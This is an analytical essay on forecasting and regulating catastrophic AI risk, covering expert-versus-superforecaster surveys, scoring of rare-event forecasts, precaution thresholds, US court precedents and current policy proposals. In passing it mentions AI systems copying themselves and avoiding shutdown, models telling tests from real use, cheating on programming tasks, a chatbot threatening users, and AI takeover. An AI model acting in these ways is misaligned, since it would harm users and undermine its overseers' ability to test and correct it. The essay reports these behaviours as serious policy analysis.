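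The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including those humanity would survive, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Opinions varied widely within each group. According to figures in AI as Normal Technology, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

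Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much over months of argument, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so they were not simply expecting different technology.

The medians may be skewed by who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers who discussed the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such risks seriously.

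The wording of the question may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probability or these risks. But even a tenfold effect would exceed the difference between the two medians for AI extinction.

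### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

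The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and prosperous. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think that some kind of takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met this definition.

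| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived.

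Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's positions, and by the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group listed them itself. However, Rosenberg and his co-authors deliberately chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not a measure of how divided experts are in general.

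### Base rates on both sides

The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies take longer to spread than their inventors expect, and that societies respond to dangers as they appear. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other animals, especially large mammals, when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups were therefore using base rates from different reference classes, although some concerned participants said that base rates were of little help with a change as radical as advanced AI.

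The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, again partly because they judged them as a class. Stella, the alias of a concerned participant, said the sceptics thought such arguments were often wrong "as a reference class". One sceptic gave the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. But one example doesn't show how often long theoretical arguments about technology fail, and their base rate will remain uncertain unless somebody measures it.

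A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four steps, and each step towards extinction has a probability of 20% given the earlier ones, the product is 0.16%. If each step towards survival has a probability of 80%, the product is 41%, which seems to leave 59% for extinction.

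The steps on both lists cannot all be necessary, because 0.16% and 41% add up to far less than 100%. If each list describes only one route to its outcome, both products are lower limits, and the probability of extinction could be anywhere between 0.16% and 59%, which is too wide a range to settle which group is right. To narrow it, the groups would have to find out what happens in cases that neither list covers, such as when developers fail to control an AI system but it has no reason to kill anyone.

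Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent. Smith's account of evidence does not resolve this dispute about what is normal.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

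### Evidence that would change their minds

The participants proposed about 250 developments that might change their forecasts, and made predictions about the most promising ones. Let C be one of these developments. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to be an average of the two estimates they would hold after learning whether C happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe | C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe | not C).

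The disagreement between the two groups shrank most when they considered a hypothetical finding, made by the end of 2030, that leading AI systems can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or from a similar project.

The median sceptic would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. The sceptics would therefore give considerable weight to a demonstrated mechanism, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance of happening. It contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, to their present estimate of 0.1%. If 2030 passed without it, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

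The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance. Without it, their median forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%, because years of progress would have passed without an ability they expected. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen that gap to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement. Some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, since it would show that testers could detect such abilities in time.

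Laboratory demonstrations had much less effect on forecasts. Participants considered the possibility that researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast in response. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate, and a sceptic thought it would only discourage people from letting AI act independently. The sceptics wanted evidence that systems could do something dangerous in the real world, so further experiments on cheating in programming tasks would probably not have changed their forecasts.

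For each group, the most informative development before 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted. The sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did. If leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

People may be poor judges of what would persuade them. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered them when governments began to pay attention. They also considered a scenario with two AI disasters before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. Their median forecast given these disasters was 37% when they had about ten minutes to think, but 17% when they had about an hour, which was lower than their initial forecast.

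### Checking the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, though both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%.

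The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about three standard tests of AI models. Across these and the olympiad, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave it 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By Bayes' rule, the olympiad result alone favours the experts' expectations about AI progress over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. But this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone could have expected the gold medal in 2025 and still thought that people would keep control of the systems that won it.

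Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on some questions about green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, experts by more. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did on these questions and the AI ones, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

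Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts did better than a typical individual's forecasts and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

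This is good evidence for the outside view on ordinary questions. It supports AI sceptics less than it seems to, because predicting no change and extending the trend give different forecasts when something is changing fast. A forecaster in 2022 who predicted no change would have expected AI's test scores to stay the same, while one who extended the trend would have expected them to keep rising. Both methods rely on the past record without considering how AI works.

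The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk. Agreement about extinction among the most accurate participants would have been a reason to trust their view, but the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy and belief. The comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship, because it used only 38 questions and the groups differed little in accuracy. Even so, the result doesn't support a confident claim that good short-term forecasters have shown one side to be right.

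### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025, the institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. With slow progress up to 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

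| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A single probability for 2100 also depends on how likely each scenario is. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and equally likely, it would be 6%. Evidence that makes rapid progress more likely therefore raises the estimate, even if it reveals nothing new about how AI systems behave. Participants expected more danger with rapid progress mainly because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. Some still doubted that a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, because smaller disasters might lead to protective rules first.

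Recent evidence suggests that AI progress has continued to outpace expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's previous survey, which asked about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then, superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts about AI progress. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

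The ninth survey also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031, which for the experts implies a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. People could later score these forecasts, and any such disaster would also provide evidence about how AI systems cause harm.

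### Scoring forecasts of rare events

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether a forecaster overestimates the risk of extinction from AI. One reason is that forecasting skill may not carry over from other subjects. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. They also give a mathematical reason, based on how people score forecasts.

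Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1% scores −4.6 if it happens and −0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who gives it one in a million scores −13.8 if it happens and almost zero if it doesn't. If one in a million is correct, the person who said 1% has overestimated the probability ten thousandfold but will nearly always lose only 0.01 points, which luck on other questions can easily hide.

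Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, which is based on squared errors. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

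The numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck accounts for most of the difference in their scores. If they answered the same questions, as people in a tournament can, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, about 140,000 questions would then be enough. Only one in a hundred of those would concern such a rare event, so a test of only such events would need about 1,400.

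A larger exaggeration would show up sooner. A few hundred questions could expose a general habit of giving a probability of 1% to events whose real probability is one in a million. Suppose someone does this for 300 independent events. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be .99^300, or about 5%, so the result favours the much lower figure by about 20 to one.

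Such a test could not detect exaggeration that occurs only in forecasts about AI. The 300 events would have to be similar enough to an AI catastrophe that the same habit would affect forecasts of both, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any event is. Their conclusion is reasonable for AI extinction, but it depends much more on the reference class problem than on the mathematics of scoring.

They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. They add in a note, however, that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5%. This figure is not exaggerated, because the forecaster should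 expect about five events in 1,000 independent cases like this.

A forecaster who underestimates the probability of an event is penalized only if the event occurs. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 50 independent events that really have a 1% chance would see none of them occur about 60% of the time. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Track records are therefore a poor way to detect either alarmism or complacency about AI extinction.

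Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones are more useful because forecasters can build a track record on them. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and experts gave it 9%.

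## What regulators may act on, and how that differs from a verdict

A court dismisses a claim that is probably false, but a government can't ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. Most people think a smoke alarm is worth buying even though few expect a house fire. A forecast of AI catastrophe is therefore of little use to a government until it knows how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify each possible measure.

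### A threshold for precautions

The reasoning that gives probability thresholds for verdicts also works for precautions. Let p be the probability that a precaution is needed, meaning that a disaster will happen without it. Let C be the net loss from acting needlessly, and B the net loss from failing to act when action was needed. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected loss of p × B, so acting is better when

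p > C / (C + B).

As before, the threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 91% if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. It is much lower when a precaution costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. Suppose $1 billion of safety testing would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government loses $1 billion if it pays for the tests needlessly, and $999 billion if it wrongly skips them, which is the damage minus the money it saved. It should therefore pay if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%.

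Most precautions can fail. If one costs k and has a probability f of preventing a loss of L, then C is k and B is f × L − k, so the threshold becomes

k / (f × L).

| Decision | C | B | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order payment in a dispute over money | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Convict somebody of a crime | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| $1 billion of tests, certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster | $1 billion | $999 billion | 0.1% |
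| The same tests, with a 10% chance of preventing it | $1 billion | $99 billion | 1% |
| A $500 billion halt to development, certain to prevent it | $500 billion | $500 billion | 50% |

Anyone who asks whether the evidence about AI is strong enough therefore has to say what it is meant to justify. Justifying the halt requires as high a probability as a civil verdict does, while justifying the tests requires only a very low one. A count of harmless inventions also can't be used to estimate f, because a government can't judge whether tests would prevent a disaster without knowing something about how it would happen. This is true even if the government takes p from a base rate.

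C is often hard to estimate because it includes benefits that a delay would postpone. Some critics would also count the attention that talk of extinction takes away from present harms, such as biased systems and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues examine this Distraction Argument and find no evidence for one part of it, that such talk drives investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Even rough estimates of C and B are better than intuition, because participants in Hartsough's experiments hardly changed their thresholds when the cost of saying yes rose tenfold.

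### When the probability is in dispute

The sceptics and the concerned participants who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 ended with median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. A policymaker who doesn't know which group is right can still use the threshold. Expected loss rises in proportion to p, so only the average of the possible values matters, weighted by how credible each one is. If the concerned group's figure gets a weight of w, the average is

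w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%.

For a measure with a threshold of 1%, the policymaker should act if w is more than about 4%. The dispute makes no difference at a threshold of 0.1%, because both groups' figures are high enough to justify acting, or at 50%, because both are too low. The two groups need to settle their disagreement only for measures whose thresholds fall between their figures.

However, the higher estimate dominates this average, as it did with Freitas-Groff's reference classes. The size of the loss causes a similar problem. Extinction would be far worse than losing $1 trillion, and some people consider the loss close to infinite because it would prevent all future lives. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. With an infinite loss, the threshold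 is zero for every precaution with any chance of working. A halt to AI development would pass, and so would a crash programme to build defensive AI first, although a government can't do both. The formula is useful only with finite losses and probabilities supported by some evidence.

A government can also pay for more evidence before it decides. Suppose the probability of the $1 trillion disaster is 10%. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $100 billion, and the halt costs $500 billion, so doing nothing is better. But if a perfect test could show whether the halt was needed, the government would order the halt only one time in ten, at an average cost of $50 billion. That is $50 billion less than the expected loss from doing nothing, so the test would be worth up to $50 billion. An imperfect test would be worth less, and one that gave its result too late would be worth nothing. People who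 would rather wait often assume they will have later chances to step in, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

### Lead in gasoline

In the 1970s, American courts had to decide how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on a danger with no past disasters to count. Refiners had been adding lead to gasoline since 1923, and about 90% of American gasoline contained it. Lead is toxic in high concentrations, people can absorb it from the air, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from exhaust fumes.

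The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA concluded that lead from exhausts posed a significant risk to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set the rules aside, but the full court upheld them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

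Judge Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He wrote that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so an unlikely harm can be as dangerous as a likelier one if it is severe enough. The risk that justifies regulation is therefore, in his words, "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The threshold k / (f × L) has the same form, because doubling the loss L halves the probability required.

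The Ethyl Corporation made a version of the track-record argument. It said that communities know from experience what plagues and storms do, but nobody had experienced a disaster from lead in exhaust fumes. Wright replied that a new threat never has a history of disasters, and that the lack of one "does not imply that no danger is posed by it".

He relied on a 1975 ruling about the Reserve Mining Company, which had discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The judges had mechanism evidence, in the form of a medical theory about cancer among asbestos workers, but no base rate, because there was no record of people falling ill from the water. They therefore thought the probability of harm was low. They still required the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the evidence was weak.

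Wright held that the EPA could use "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not "hunches or wild guesses". It did not need the 95% certainty that scientists usually want before calling something a fact. He also considered some risks too remote to matter much, citing an earlier ruling that let a nuclear regulator give only minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident.

The case is weaker support for action on AI than it first appears, for two reasons. The judges decided only that the EPA had a rational basis for its decision, not that leaded gasoline was dangerous. And Congress had chosen the precautionary standard itself, while requiring proof of an actual adverse effect in another section of the same act. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the ruling, took the close vote as a sign that judges still had difficulty reviewing decisions about the future.

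The evidence also differs. Lead from other sources had already poisoned people, so the dispute was mostly about how much exhaust fumes contributed. There is no such record for the later steps of the power-seeking argument. *Ethyl* shows that a regulator can act without waiting for the first disaster, but the EPA had good evidence for most of the steps by which lead from exhaust reaches children.

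### A significant risk

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a regulator in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest feasible limit, unless industry could prove that some level was safe.

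Justice Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that the old limit left workers with a significant risk before it could impose a new one. Three other justices joined him on this point, and a fifth voted to strike down the new limit on the separate ground that Congress had given the agency too much power without guidance.

Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapour with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant and try to reduce it. In the same part of the opinion, which only two other justices joined, he put the burden on OSHA to prove that it was "at least more likely than not"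 that the old limit left a significant risk.

Under this standard, the risk to a worker can be as low as one in a thousand, but the agency must be more than 50% sure that the risk is at least that high. This can give odd results when experts disagree. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology has a one in ten risk of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance that it has no risk. The overall probability of disaster is 3%, thirty times Stevens's one in a thousand. But the regulator thinks there is probably no risk, so on a literal reading of the standard it couldn't act. It would be wrongly treating a 30% probability as zero, much as a court could wrongly treat a 55% probability as a certainty in the case of the baby's oxygen supply.

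Stevens softened the standard in ways that reduce this problem. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. It could also check those assumptions by requiring medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and it could tighten the limit later.

OSHA might even have met the standard if it had tried. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 would die over a 45-year working life, or one in 2,000, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. The justices expressed no view on whether the evidence could have justified a new limit. OSHA lost because it relied on a general policy about carcinogens and never made a finding about benzene at 10 parts per million.

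The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe is slightly above one in a thousand, so on Stevens's examples even the sceptics' figure might count as a significant risk. But a forecast is not itself a finding, and an agency that cited only a panel's median would have trouble showing a court why the figure was reasonable. It could at least defend its reasoning if it set out the evidence for each step.

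### Who is using the statistic

In the Blue Bus case, the injured person offers the statistic to make the company pay. In the AI debate, people usually offer a base rate as a reason to leave developers alone, which is how a defendant would use it. Courts have been much less wary of statistics that help a defendant. The judges in the Bendectin case used the rate of birth defects to reject the families' claims. In the cab problem, the Blue company could fairly point out that it owns only 15% of the cabs.

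Courts' reluctance to give verdicts on bare statistics therefore doesn't justify excluding the track record from the debate. What it implies about the record's weight depends on the purpose of the courts' rule. If the rule exists because nobody should draw a firm conclusion from a count alone, then the sceptic can't conclude that AI is safe, just as the pedestrian can't conclude that the bus was Blue. If it exists to protect people from losing something important on thin evidence, it protects the public as well as developers.

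Some base rates favour restrictions, such as how often large animals died out after humans arrived. A government that closed a particular company on that basis alone would come close to holding it liable purely on statistics, which the Massachusetts court refused to do to Rapid Transit.

### The burden of proof and the default

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. It matters for AI because so much of the evidence is missing. Software companies can ordinarily release a product without first showing that it is safe, while drug companies cannot. If the law treats AI developers like software companies, the people who want restrictions have to make their case, and the harmlessness of earlier inventions is just additional support for the developers. If it treats them like drug companies, developers have to show that their systems are safe.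 The record of earlier inventions would not help them much, just as a drug company could not get a new medicine approved by pointing out that most earlier medicines had killed nobody.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at around its present level, should face minimal new regulation. It treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a separate case.

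One reason to put the burden on developers is that they know most about their own systems, as Hertz knew most about its trucks. A regulator that bears the burden may depend on the companies for its evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, describes the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. It distinguishes commenters who use evidence to narrow the options to a policy they already favour from those who use it to widen them.

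The main argument against putting the burden of proof on developers is that nobody can prove that a system will never cause a catastrophe. OSHA's policy had the same defect, since industry could hardly prove that a low dose of benzene would never harm anyone. Congress can shift the burden, and Stevens noted that it had done so for some toxic substances. But a burden that no developer could meet would amount to a ban, so a workable rule would have to state what a developer must show, such as the results of particular tests or the presence of particular safeguards.

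### Grounds that people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor have a political objection to basing policy on forecasts of extinction. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that restricts people has to explain why, and it can't do so if its only ground is a forecaster's guess. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, which would mostly hurt the people who benefit from such models. They conclude that only those who want restrictions must justify their estimates.

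Nesson worried about whether the public could accept a verdict as a report of what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with the reasons for a decision, which is a more demanding test because people can accept a decision for bad reasons. Their objection is a good one against a policy that rests on a survey median, but it is weaker against mechanism evidence. The EPA never gave a probability that lead would harm a child, but it published three long documents on the health effects, which its critics could answer point by point.

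The principle also depends on what counts as limiting freedom. A decision to leave developers alone rests on the belief that the risk is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. If a developer exposes the public to a danger it has not agreed to, the government may be protecting the public's freedom by stepping in. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state needs a better reason to coerce people than to leave them alone. That view is respectable, but it needs support from political philosophy, because uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe does not support it.

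Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

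### Demands for more evidence

A high standard of evidence can also serve people who would prefer no rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill aimed partly at future disasters from advanced models. Members of Congress opposed it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

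Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards some risks and away from others. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. With the Jeffreys prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions, nine successes would still leave a 5% chance of disaster on the tenth flight.

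Casper and his co-authors also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called such a demand "always a formula for inaction and delay". They see a conflict of interest in the present debate too. Seventeen researchers published an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies, but the article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies.

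The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, though a conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong. The history is a poor guide to how often delay is a mistake, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. A list of false alarms could make waiting look wise, but it wouldn't give a base rate either.

Their best argument rests on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional information on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering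 the most advanced models, paying outside experts to assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Such rules have a low C in the threshold, because a company that registers a harmless model wastes only some time on paperwork. A government may also learn from them whether it needs a more expensive measure, and the perfect test was worth up to $50 billion because it provided that information. But paperwork does not stop a dangerous system. If nobody would act on the reports, f is close to zero and even a rule with a low C is not worth having. Casper and colleagues partly address this by proposing that courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

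Process rules also largely meet Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions, since they would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. The two sides disagree much more about substantive rules than about measures to gather more information.

### Official approaches

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts, including Casper and Kapoor, contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

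How evenly balanced the dilemma is depends on the policy measure. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting rule more easily than a company can recall a model that anyone has been able to download. Waiting may also produce less evidence than people expect. Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability.

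Companies themselves have sometimes acted without proof. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not wait until the danger was more likely than not. The safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm, so a low threshold for acting was reasonable.

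After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. It notes that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. But physicists can make that prediction from well-tested theory, and there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave. The report's main recommendations, on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, would help to fill that gap.

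The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two elements that Wright identified in the concept of danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with arguments about its particular model. Similarly, in *Kaminsky*, the logo on the truck raised a presumption that Hertz had the chance to answer. The Act uses a model's membership in the class of large models to decide who has to provide individualized evidence.

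If the presumption stands, the developer has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it does not have to withdraw the model. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the act fully covered nine of their 15 proposals and partly covered five more. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but think it may be the best one available until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

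### Safeguards before further progress

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common requirements that would determine when companies may keep scaling up their systems. He wanted progress that "leaves the future in humanity's hands", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made the more definite proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

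This would reverse the usual default at each limit. A developer could carry on below the limit unless somebody showed a reason to stop, but once it reached the limit it would have to stop until it had shown a reason to continue. It would need evidence about the system itself, because the harmless record of earlier inventions, or even of the company's own earlier models, is a poor guide to whether the safeguards would work on a more capable system.

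The proposed agreement is among companies, so it would not have the force of law unless governments adopted it. It also leaves open who would judge whether safeguards are adequate. If the companies judged their own safeguards, they would have the burden of proof and also decide whether they had met it. TechRepublic doubts whether rival companies and governments can agree on limits before commercial and military competition makes slowing down too hard.

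Whether the limits work also depends on how the companies measure ability. Pachocki suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. If he is right, a company could build a dangerous system without ever reaching the limit at which it must show its safeguards.
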